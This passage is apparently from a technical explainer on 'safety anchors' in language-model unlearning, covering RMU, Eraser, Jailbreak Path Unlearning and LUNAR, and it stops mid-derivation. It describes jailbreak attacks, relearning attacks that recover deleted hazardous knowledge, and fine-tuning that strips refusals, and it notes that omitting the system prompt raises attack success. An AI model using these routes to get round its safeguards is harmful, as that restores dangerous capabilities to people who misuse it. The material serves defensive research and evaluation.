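# Safety anchors in language model unlearning and resistance to relearning

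## What a safety anchor is and which problem it addresses

A safety anchor is a record of a language model's internal state when the model behaves safely, usually when it refuses a harmful request. In later training, developers add a penalty that grows as the model's internal state on harmful requests drifts from this record. Two papers apply the idea to different problems. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) repair models that still give harmful answers to cleverly written prompts after an attempt to delete the harmful material. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) try to preserve a model's refusals while a customer trains it further.

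The internal state in question is a list of numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's hidden state, or representation, at that layer. The last token's hidden state at the last layer matters most directly, because the model picks its next token from that vector alone. Lu and colleagues write the score of a candidate token $t$ as

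$$\text{Score}(t) = h^\top w_t$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $w_t$ is a fixed vector belonging to the token. A higher score means a higher probability. If $h$ sits close to where it sits when the model is about to write "I cannot", the reply will begin as a refusal. Hidden states at earlier layers affect the answer too, but only through whatever the layers above do with them.

Hidden states are vectors, so researchers can store the state in which a model refuses, measure how far other states are from it, and use that distance directly in a training objective.

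### Unlearning and its standard objective

The usual safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. A model trained this way is called aligned, but the harmful knowledge remains in its weights, and a well-built prompt may still extract it. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the knowledge or behaviour itself. Ideally, the resulting model would match one that had never seen the material. Retraining from scratch without that material would achieve this, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) rules it out for models with billions of weights because of the cost.

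Practical methods work with two collections of examples instead. The forget set holds the material whose influence should go, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should stay as good as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, for example, used biology papers as a forget set for hazardous biological knowledge and general encyclopedia text as the retain set. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective as

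$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_h(D_f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_u(D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ falls as the harmful answers become less likely, or as a stock refusal becomes more likely. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ rises when the model gets worse at ordinary text. The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them: a large value protects general ability at the price of weaker forgetting, and a small value does the reverse.

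### Away, anywhere, or somewhere in particular

Training can lower both losses in many ways that affect the hidden states differently. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ask where a hidden state should go once it has left the region that produces harmful text.

Gradient ascent, the oldest and simplest unlearning method, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, so the model becomes steadily worse at predicting that text. The loss does not specify where the hidden states should end up, and it has no natural stopping point. When Ling and colleagues asked a model unlearned this way which pigment makes plants green, it returned a string of punctuation marks.

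Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, supplies a destination but an arbitrary one. Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. The two losses, averaged over tokens, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\|^2$$

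Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being trained, $h_0(t)$ is the same state in a frozen copy of the original model, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The forget loss applies to hazardous text and the retain loss to everything else. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, says that RMU aims to scramble the model's activations on hazardous data.

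The method worked well by the measures used in 2024. Li and colleagues tested it on WMDP, their benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

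However, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed that steering hidden states towards a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. That may be tolerable when somebody asks about weaponising a virus, but it is less so when harmless questions are also affected. In Ling and colleagues' example, the RMU model named chlorophyll correctly when the plant question stood alone, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the same question.

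A target state that the later layers already turn into sensible text should avoid this. It could be the state in which the model refuses, or a state that ordinary, harmless text produces. Every anchor method picks such a target and pulls hidden states towards it.

### The general anchor loss

In its general form the training objective adds one term to whatever the model is otherwise learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \|h_\theta(x_i) - a_i\|^2$$

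The task loss may be a customer's fine-tuning objective or an unlearning objective. The $x_i$ are $K$ inputs on which the developer wants safe behaviour, $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's current hidden state on each, and $a_i$ is the reference state, or anchor. With squared distance, the penalty pulls a hidden state back harder the further it moves from its anchor, and $\lambda$ scales the strength of that pull. Lu and colleagues use this form, with the aligned model's own state on each harmful request as the reference. Other versions use an average instead of individual references, or the angle between two vectors instead of squared distance.

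The penalty closely resembles RMU's retain loss in that both keep a hidden state near its value in a frozen copy of the model. RMU does this on harmless text while scrambling hidden states on the other text, whereas Lu and colleagues do it on harmful requests while the rest of the model adapts to new data. The penalty is zero whenever the chosen states match their references, even if the model has changed at other layers or on other inputs. Any wider protection has to come from how neural networks generalise, and only experiments can show whether it exists.

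Four questions therefore bring out most of what separates one anchor method from another.

1. What does the anchor consist of? It may be one stored state per prompt, or an average over many safe states. An average is less sensitive to the quirks of a single prompt, but it can be a point that the model never occupies on any real input.
2. At which layer does it act? A match at the final layer settles the scores for the next token, though not for the tokens after that. A match at a middle layer settles less, since further training can change how the layers above read the same state.
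3. On which inputs does it act? The developer picks a limited set of harmful prompts, and an attacker will use others.
4. Who enforces it, and when? An anchor that a developer uses in a one-off repair before release has done its work by the time an attacker arrives. An anchor that must be present during later fine-tuning needs someone to keep it in the loss. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can do that. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can simply leave the term out.

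Authors use the word "anchor" loosely, and its meaning varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "safety anchor" to mean the centre of a group of safe hidden states. Lu and colleagues use "safety anchors" to mean the risky requests, though "anchor prompts" is a better name because the stored states do the anchoring. Ling and colleagues take their anchors from ordinary retain text, with no refusal involved.

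Three other works use "anchor" or "anchoring" for something other than a stored safe state. The "utility anchor" in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) is a dataset of harmless prompts with safe responses. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), "anchor-first" and "anchor-last" name the two directions of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Shankar and colleagues call it "anchoring" when an unlearning method compares the model's output probabilities with those of a frozen reference model.

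### Three threats

People have proposed anchors against attacks that differ in what the attacker can touch and in what comes back if the attack succeeds.

| Threat | What the attacker does | What comes back | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Writes a prompt; the weights stay as they are | A harmful answer to that prompt | Attack success rate: the percentage of attack prompts that get a harmful answer |
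| Relearning attack | Fine-tunes an unlearned model, often on few examples | Knowledge or behaviour that unlearning had suppressed | Accuracy or answer quality on the forgotten material |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Fine-tunes an aligned model on data that includes harmful answers | Compliance with harmful requests in general | Harmful score: the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a moderation model labels harmful |

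Relearning attacks and harmful fine-tuning both change a model's weights, but they differ in what they are meant to achieve. A relearning attack is meant to recover material that somebody has tried to delete. In harmful fine-tuning, the model still has all its knowledge, and the goal is to remove its refusals. The training data also differ, because a relearning attack can succeed with data that contain nothing harmful.

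Unlearning should in principle be a strong defence against jailbreaks because a model can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have, as Li and colleagues argued in 2024. But Wang and colleagues found that jailbreaks still worked on an unlearned model, and that in the middle layers the successful prompts mostly activated parameters that the erasure had not changed. They use an anchor to address this. Their method, Jailbreak Path Unlearning, pulls the states that such prompts produce towards a safe average. Lu and colleagues wanted an anchor because earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning failed when the training went on for long enough. Their Safety Bottleneck Regularization holds the final hidden state in place during the customer's training. The attack success rate in one paper and the harmful score in the other measure different things on different models, so they are not interchangeable.

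### How easily unlearned models relearn

The evidence on relearning comes from models without anchors. It helps show what unlearning achieves on its own, and therefore how much an anchor would have to add.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of public text that was only loosely related to the deleted material and contained no answers to the test questions. They had another model grade the fine-tuned models' answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 10, and compared these grades with those from before fine-tuning. Zephyr averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. With four other unlearning methods, the average rose back to between 4.97 and 6.14.

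Relearning also worked on copyrighted text. A model fine-tuned on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel could continue passages from the excerpt with a word-overlap score of 0.84 out of 1. Unlearning with gradient ascent cut the score to 0.19, and further training on general facts about the characters, with no text from the excerpt, raised it back to 0.78. An attacker needs only the ability to fine-tune the model, which open weights provide and some companies sell as a service.

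RMU held up somewhat better in these tests. Hu and colleagues could easily recover the model's multiple-choice answers but could not effectively recover its sentence completions, so how much protection a method appears to give depends partly on which of the two is tested.

An obvious objection to experiments of this kind is that the extra training may teach the model the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to rule this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the dates can't be worked out from one another, any recovery on the held-out facts must come from information still in the weights.

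For facts the model had learned in its original training, recovery was at least 88% with every method Deeb and Roger tried, including RMU, when unlearning reduced general accuracy by no more than 5%. Recovery here is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining as a percentage of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not help much. In one RMU run, accuracy on the retain questions dropped to 25%, yet retraining still brought back the held-out facts. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods had mostly hidden the information. Shankar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of the literature to mid-2026. They find that no family of methods achieves strict forgetting, which requires the unlearned model to match one that never saw the data.

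In one exception, Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, but not for RMU. Knowledge learned late in training seems easier to remove. This probably helps to explain why Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning did make recovery harder in experiments on material they had also added by fine-tuning. Benchmarks built on invented facts may therefore make the methods they test look more effective than they are.

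*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that data with similar sentence structure brings unlearned knowledge back more than data on the same topic does. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had supported the topic explanation. The experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. The researchers made a model unlearn ten of these authors, then tested whether relearning would make it give their full names again. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. A second asked for the full names of different authors, using the same wording as the test questions. On a scale where 1 means identical strings, the same-wording set scored 0.45 for similarity to the test questions and the same-topic set scored 0.23.

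The same-wording set recovered more names than the same-topic set with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-topic set recovered no names, while a few updates on the same-wording set were enough to recover some. Yoon and colleagues also reran the BLUR comparison, in which the on-topic datasets were larger and so received more training updates. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps, most of the on-topic datasets' advantage disappeared.

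TOFU consists of invented facts added by fine-tuning, so Deeb and Roger's caution applies to the main experiment. The BLUR rerun does cover knowledge from original training, but its datasets differ little in sentence structure (0.18 to 0.22 on the WMDP part), so it is stronger evidence against topic as the cause of relearning than for sentence structure. Among other explanations, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes RMU's fragility to changes that lie largely along the dominant directions of the hidden states, where later training easily reverses them. Either way, the finding is a problem for a company that screens customers' fine-tuning data, because a filter that looks for dangerous subjects would pass a harmless dataset whose sentence structure could bring back unlearned knowledge.

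Anchors that point at refusal teach a model to respond differently without removing what it knows, and the existing evidence suggests that refusal is easy to undo. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, fine-tuned several unlearned versions of Zephyr on ten examples from the forget set. The original model answered 64.6% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. After this fine-tuning, the RMU version was back at 48.4%, and a version trained to prefer refusals over the harmful answers was at 54.5%. Yoon and colleagues found safety training far more vulnerable than unlearning proper when the relearning data shared the sentence structure of the forgotten questions. These are the only two refusal-based results available so far, and both come from training on the text of refusals, with no stored hidden state as a target.

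## Jailbreak Path Unlearning: repairing an unlearned model towards a safe average

Wang and colleagues found that a Llama-2 chat model was still open to jailbreaks after unlearning with Eraser, an earlier method. Much of Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) is designed to address Eraser's weaknesses. JPU pulls the model's hidden states towards a safe average, trains the model on jailbreaks that currently succeed against it, and concentrates the changes on the connections that carry the harmful signal.

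### Why jailbreaks got through Eraser

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and had an uncensored model answer them. They then trained an aligned model to make those answers less likely, with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Eraser}} = \max(0,\ \gamma + \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{know}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$$

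The forget loss here is the log-probability of the harmful answers, which is negative. Once training pushes it down to $-\gamma$ ($\gamma$ is 2 in the paper), the first term is zero, which gives gradient ascent a stopping point. The knowledge loss keeps the model's answers close to the original model's on harmless questions about things that the harmful answers mention, such as what a chemical is used for. The refusal loss does the same for the model's refusals. During training, Lu, Zeng and colleagues also surround each harmful request with random text to imitate how a jailbreak disguises a request.

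Eraser did well in its own paper's tests, which used another language model to judge the answers. AIM, a widely shared role-play jailbreak, succeeded on 19.61% of AdvBench requests before training and 0.57% after. The success rate of a jailbreak that rewrites requests persuasively fell from 67.30% to 8.84%.

A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that harmful knowledge has gone, because a model that has become worse at following instructions also gets worse at following harmful ones. In one of their control experiments, they replaced the harmful answers with random strings of tokens and trained the model to forget those, without the other two losses. AIM's success rate still fell to 5.38%, and the model's average score on general benchmarks dropped by about two points. When they put the other two losses back, the benchmark score recovered and AIM's success rate returned to 19.03%.

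Wang and colleagues analyzed an Eraser-treated model in two ways. They first used SNIP, which estimates how much each weight matters for a given output by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss, to find the neurons most important for plain harmful requests and those most important for successful jailbreaks. The two sets barely overlapped in the middle layers. They interpreted this to mean that Eraser had addressed the neurons that plain requests rely on, while the jailbreaks relied on others.

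They then traced how the signal travels between layers, using a technique called Inter-layer Gradient Integration. The paths that jailbreaks took through the middle layers gradually converged with those of plain harmful requests, and by the final layers both led to the same kind of unsafe output. If this is right, a defence that edits a fixed set of neurons will always be vulnerable to a prompt that takes another path, and it makes more sense to target the paths themselves, particularly where they converge.

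The diagnosis is plausible but indirect. Wang and colleagues identify the "erased" region by the neurons that plain harmful requests use, which may not match the weights Eraser changed most. Overlap is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. They attribute Eraser's failure to low overlap between neurons in the middle layers, yet they present a drop in the overlap between paths after JPU training as evidence of success. These are different measurements, so the two claims don't contradict each other, but neither measurement establishes that the paths cause the harmful answers. An experiment described below, in which they chose the connections at random, provides better evidence.

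An independent test partly supports the diagnosis. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) adapted Eraser to models that they were also training on medical questions, then tested them with 20 types of jailbreak not included in the training. On OLMo-2-7B, an open model, Eraser reduced the success rate of direct harmful questions to zero on both test sets, but jailbreak versions succeeded 45.1% and 40.3% of the time. After medical training alone, the jailbreak success rates were 45.9% and 45.6%, so Eraser made almost no difference against jailbreaks. But on Llama-3.2-3B, the adapted Eraser held the same jailbreaks below 1%, compared with about 60% after medical training alone. The gap that Wang and colleagues found in one Llama-2 model evidently exists in some models and not in others.

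### Finding the failures and choosing the connections

Wang and colleagues state their goal as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_p(\Phi(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_u(D_r)$$

The attacker picks a strategy $\pi$ for writing prompts. Each prompt $x$ activates a path $\Phi(x)$ through the model, and the path loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is high when that path leads to harmful output. The defender adjusts the weights to keep this loss low even against the attacker's best strategy. The last term is the usual retain loss, here called the utility loss. JPU cannot search every possible strategy, so it repeats three stages that approximate this optimization.

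In the first stage, JPU looks for prompts that the current model fails on. It starts with a buffer of about 200 jailbreak templates and suffixes, which Wang and colleagues combined with harmful requests from AdvB-Short, a 50-request subset of AdvBench. At each iteration, JPU draws a batch from the buffer and computes a refusal loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to reply with a standard refusal. If the loss is above 0.5, JPU keeps the prompt and creates variants by altering the harmful request. It discards prompts that the model already refuses. The remaining prompts and their variants form the training batch, and JPU adds the new ones that work to the buffer. Wang and colleagues call this on-policy mining because the training data follow the model's current weaknesses.

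The refusal loss is an easily computed substitute for checking whether an answer is harmful. A model that refused in unusual words could have a high loss and count as a failure, which would waste some training but do little damage.

The second stage scores the connections. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin with an agreeable word, after which it tends to carry on with the answer. JPU therefore takes the score of the token "Sure" at the last layer as the point where harmful paths end, and works backwards from it. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ the score is

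$$\text{Flow}^{(l,i)} = |W^{(l,i)}|\cdot|A^{(l,i)} \odot \nabla A^{(l,i)}|$$

where $W$ is the weight, $A$ is the neuron's activation and $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the "Sure" score with respect to that activation. The product of activation and gradient estimates how much the "Sure" score would change if the neuron were silent. It is a first-order estimate, accurate for small changes, and far cheaper than the full path-tracing method that Wang and colleagues used in the diagnosis.

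JPU computes the same score on a batch of ordinary text and subtracts it, so the connections that still score high are those that matter for jailbreaks but matter little for anything else. It records the top $p\%$ of connections in a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which connections the safety training may change.

The standard setting is $p = 0.05$, which could mean 5% or 0.05% of the connections. Wang and colleagues write "top-$p$%" and label the axis of their graph in percent, which would make it 0.05%. They tried values from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that very small masks weakened the defence and very large ones harmed general ability.

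In the third stage, JPU updates the model. Wang and colleagues decided against deleting the marked connections because deletion suppresses an output without teaching the model what to do instead.

### The loss and its safe centroid

The objective for each iteration has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in B_t}\big[\mathcal{L}_h(x) + 4.0\,\mathcal{L}_s(H_{\text{curr}}, H_{\text{safe}})\big] + 1.0\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\mathcal{L}_u(x)\big]$$

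$B_t$ is the current batch of jailbreaks. The refusal loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ trains the model to answer them with a stock refusal. The anchor loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the distance between the model's current hidden state $H_{\text{curr}}$ and the safe centroid $H_{\text{safe}}$. It is a version of the general anchor loss that uses one average instead of the individual references. The utility loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. Wang and colleagues chose the weights 4.0 and 1.0 by trying combinations on separate validation data.

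The mask applies to only part of this objective. With $m_t$ for the mask and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{rect}} \odot m_t + \lambda \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rect}}$ stands for the refusal and anchor losses together. Those two change only the marked connections, but the utility loss can change every weight in the model. JPU also draws up a new mask at each iteration, so the safety training may reach many more connections over a whole run than it does in any one step.

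Wang and colleagues say little about the anchor. They describe $H_{\text{safe}}$ as the centroid of a reference safety anchor, which the training procedure receives as an input. They don't say which prompts produced the safe hidden states, how many prompts they used, which layer or token the states came from, or how they measured distance. It is also unclear whether the anchor moves during training. Their main text places the centroid in the current model, which suggests that JPU recalculates it as training proceeds, but their pseudocode lists it as a prerequisite for training.

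Anyone reproducing JPU would have to guess at all of this, and the guesses could matter a good deal. An average over refusals of harmful requests would pull jailbreaks towards refusal, while an average over harmless conversations would pull them towards ordinary text. The refusal loss makes the first more likely, but Wang and colleagues don't confirm it. The weight of 4.0 is also hard to interpret. A squared distance across thousands of dimensions can be very large, while a distance based on the angle between two vectors usually runs from 0 to 2. Depending on the distance used, the same weight could make the anchor dominate training or barely affect it.

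A single average may also not be the best target. *NeuroArmor* (2026) describes a defence that corrects a prompt's hidden states at run time, without changing the weights, by comparing them with those of safe variants of the same prompt. Steering every prompt in one general safe direction helped, but much less than using these prompt-specific references. Going from one safe variant to three cut attack success substantially, while a fourth and fifth added little. These results suggest that a single average discards information about what a safe response to a particular prompt looks like, though they may not carry over to JPU, which trains the weights.

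### Results on two Llama models

Wang and colleagues tested JPU on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two aligned chat models that had not been through Eraser or any other unlearning method. Eraser was a competing method in the comparison, trained separately from the same starting point. JPU might well work as a repair, but although the diagnosis concerns an unlearned model, none of the reported experiments applies JPU to one.

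The word "unlearning" in the name also overstates what JPU does. Its objective has no term like Eraser's forget loss, which directly makes harmful answers less likely. JPU trains the model to refuse and moves its hidden states, which is closer to safety training on adversarial prompts than to removing knowledge.

The strongest competitor was Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), introduced in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). CKU also uses importance scores to divide up the network, but in the opposite way. It locks the neurons that matter most for useful knowledge and updates the rest by gradient ascent on harmful answers. Locking 80% of the neurons in the trained layers gave the best protection.

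The main test was MIX-JAIL, a set of about 70,000 jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues built by applying templates and suffixes from six attack methods to the 50 requests in AdvB-Short. They also used several older attacks, including AutoDAN, which searches for effective prompts with a genetic algorithm. They ran AutoDAN on AdvBench and on AdvExtent, which rewords AdvBench's topics as new requests. They measured false refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can look dangerous. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

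| Model and test | Original model | Eraser | CKU | JPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, MIX-JAIL | 21.15 | 14.76 | 8.15 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2, AutoDAN on AdvExtent | 27.10 | 17.27 | 12.71 | 11.59 |
| Llama-2, false refusals | 28.80 | 33.33 | 25.56 | 22.40 |
| Llama-3, MIX-JAIL | 16.43 | 15.90 | 14.10 | 12.20 |
| Llama-3, AutoDAN on AdvExtent | 24.46 | 15.11 | 9.83 | 11.15 |
| Llama-3, false refusals | 3.20 | 5.22 | 5.11 | 1.60 |

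JPU removed almost four fifths of the successful attacks in MIX-JAIL on Llama-2, but only about a quarter on Llama-3. It still came first on Llama-3, but mostly because no method worked well on that model. The others all finished between 14.10% and 15.90%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two models. They ran their ablations on Llama-2, so the detailed evidence for JPU's design comes from the model on which it worked best.

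CKU beat JPU in one comparison, AutoDAN on AdvExtent with Llama-3, where CKU scored 9.83% and JPU scored 11.15% (lower is better). Safe Unlearning also slightly beat JPU there, at 10.79%.

The false refusal rates are the most encouraging part of the results. Training a model to refuse jailbreaks can easily make it refuse harmless questions too, and every competing method raised the false refusal rate on Llama-3. JPU halved it, and also lowered it on Llama-2. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, so the damage that Lu, Zeng and colleagues found in their random-token experiment can't account for JPU's protection.

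### How the scoring affects the comparison

Wang and colleagues measure attack success as Shi and colleagues did for CKU, by searching each response for phrases typical of a refusal and counting the attack as successful if there are none. This measure favors JPU, because JPU's refusal loss trains the model to produce such phrases. It would also count a response as safe if the response opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer.

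The same keyword search would also count an incoherent but safe answer as a successful attack, because the answer contains no refusal. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), which introduced Safe Unlearning, reports that Circuit Breaker, another of JPU's competitors, tends to answer jailbreaks this way. Circuit Breaker's 11.15% on MIX-JAIL with Llama-2 may therefore overstate how much harmful text it produced.

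Attack success rates from different papers can't be compared directly, even for nominally the same attack, because the choice of judge and attack settings can change them a lot. For the original Llama-2 model on AdvBench, Lu, Zeng and colleagues measured a 40.57% success rate for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a suffix. Shi and colleagues measured 11.54% using keyword matching as the judge and a simplified version of the attack.

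Even within JPU's results table, the comparison on the older attacks is less direct than it looks. For these attacks, every figure for the original models and the competing methods matches Shi and colleagues' to the second decimal place. Wang and colleagues appear to have copied these figures and added a row for JPU. GCG and AutoDAN search for new prompts against each model, so small differences in how long or how well they search could affect the ranking. MIX-JAIL was new, so its results are the better basis for comparing the methods.

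Wang and colleagues also leave out the hardest test that Shi and colleagues ran. It uses an attack that changes how the model samples its words but not the request, and it omits the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In this test, Shi and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 92% of the time on the original Llama-2 model and 71% with CKU. With a system prompt, it succeeded 19% of the time on the original model, 7% with CKU and 1% with JPU. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so the test without one is more realistic for such models.

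### How much the anchor contributes

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of JPU mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time and measuring attack success on MIX-JAIL with Llama-2.

| Version of JPU | Attack success (%) | Average utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections in the mask | 20.0 | 56.4 |
| Fixed buffer, no on-policy mining | 7.9 | 57.6 |
| SNIP scores in place of flow scores | 7.7 | 57.0 |
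| No utility loss | 5.1 | 56.0 |
| No safety anchor | 4.9 | 57.0 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 57.6 |

Removing the anchor raised attack success by half a percentage point, the smallest effect of any change tested. It also lowered utility by 0.6 points, so the anchor may help a little with both. But even without the anchor, JPU's attack success rate is well below CKU's 8.15%, so most of its advantage comes from something other than the anchor.

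The drop in attack success comes mainly from choosing the right connections. With a random mask of the same size, attack success was almost as high as in the original model, even though training used the same losses. This experiment best supports the idea of jailbreak paths, because changing where the training acts had a large effect. Flow scores also did better than SNIP scores, though the gap was much smaller.

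Wang and colleagues also restricted the training to different layers and tested the results on three of the attack methods in MIX-JAIL. Attack success averaged 23.05% when they trained only the early layers, 13.08% for the middle layers, 10.78% for the last four, and 6.54% for the layers from the middle to the end. This fits the finding that harmful paths converge late, though training only the last four layers was less effective than training from the middle to the end.

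Removing the anchor has little effect, possibly because the refusal loss already trains the model to refuse the same prompts. A model that refuses will probably have hidden states near those of other refusals, which leaves the anchor little to correct. Training with the anchor and no refusal loss would show what the anchor can do by itself, but Wang and colleagues don't report that experiment.

### Does the protection extend to new attacks?

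Wang and colleagues present JPU as a defence against attacks that keep evolving. MIX-JAIL is a weak test of this because five of its six attack methods also supplied material for the training buffer. These are CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code; GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo, which rewrite or evolve prompts; and AmpleGCG, which generates suffixes. The sixth, JailBroken, contributes only 24 of MIX-JAIL's 1,481 templates and suffixes. Wang and colleagues describe the buffer's templates as held out, so the test may not repeat their exact wording, but it does repeat the styles of attack.

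The harmful requests also overlap, because the buffer draws on AdvB-Short and MIX-JAIL applies its templates to the same 50 requests. Since the 70,000 test prompts are built from so few requests, the size of the test set is little evidence of how well JPU handles harmful subjects it has not seen.

This also affects the comparison with other methods. Wang and colleagues don't describe training any competing method on JPU's buffer, so JPU may be the only one trained on these styles of attack. The random-mask experiment shows that such training isn't sufficient, at least when it can change only an arbitrary set of connections. A fairer control would be plain refusal training on the same buffer, with all weights trainable.

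JailBroken, the one unfamiliar method, succeeded 3.19% of the time against JPU on Llama-2. This low rate may only mean that JailBroken is easy to stop, since the version of JPU trained only on early layers also held it to 4.17% despite doing badly overall.

In a more informative ablation, Wang and colleagues trained JPU with only code-based attacks in the buffer, then tested it on other kinds of attack. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 16.4% to 0.6%, so the protection extended to a kind of attack missing from training. AutoDAN-Turbo's fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. It fell further, to 17.1%, when the buffer included attacks of the same kind, and to 12.7% with the full buffer. JPU therefore generalises to some extent, but it did much better against a strong attack after training on similar ones. On-policy mining helped in every case. For example, with the full set of attacks but a fixed buffer,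 AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 21.5%.

The older attacks give some evidence of how JPU handles new requests. Most of AdvBench's 520 requests are not among the 50 that JPU trained on, and AutoDAN succeeded on only 3.46% of AdvBench with Llama-2. It succeeded on 11.59% of AdvExtent, which covers the same topics in new wording. JPU's buffer contains no version of the sampling attack, yet that attack's success rate fell to 1% with a system prompt. The AutoDAN and sampling results are better evidence of generalisation than the headline figure on MIX-JAIL.

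*Steering Beyond the Support* proposes a way to depend less on known attacks. Its method simulates unsafe hidden states inside the model, without using jailbreak prompts, and trains a small steering component to move them back towards refusal. Across three models and six types of jailbreak, it often brought attack success below 5%. JPU's mining stage, by contrast, can only find weaknesses that its starting templates or its modified versions of them expose.

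None of these tests changes the model's weights after training. Wang and colleagues did not test whether relearning or harmful fine-tuning would bring back a JPU model's harmful behaviour. There is reason to doubt that JPU would prevent this, because it mostly teaches refusal and its anchor plays no part in later training. Wang and colleagues mention parameter-level manipulation only in their limitations, as a kind of attack that a future version of the buffer might include.

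## LUNAR and Geometric Unlearning: moving forgotten material to where the model declines to answer

LUNAR and Geometric Unlearning move the hidden states of forgotten material to a region where the model already declines to answer, and rely on the later layers to turn those states into a sensible "I don't know". Unlike JPU, they don't train on refusal text. Both methods are meant to remove particular facts, such as a private person's details, and most of the tests use invented people and companies.

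### How LUNAR redirects hidden states

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, criticise how models behave after earlier unlearning methods. They made a Llama-2 model forget a fictitious contract and then asked for its date. After gradient ascent the model gave a wrong date, and after RMU it produced broken text. The original model, which had never seen the contract, replied that it had no access to that information. LUNAR tries to make a model respond this way after unlearning.

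LUNAR needs reference prompts that the model already declines. Shen and colleagues use either harmful requests, which an aligned model refuses, or 200 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. The reference prompts don't have to be related to the forgotten material.

LUNAR runs the reference set $D_{\text{ref}}$ and the forget set $D_f$ through the model, averages the hidden states of each at a chosen layer $l$, and subtracts one average from the other:

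$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}} a^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f} a^{(l)}(x)$$

Here $a^{(l)}(x)$ is the original model's hidden state on prompt $x$. The result $r^{(l)}$, which they call the unlearning vector, points from the forgotten material to the region where the model declines. The target for each hidden state is then

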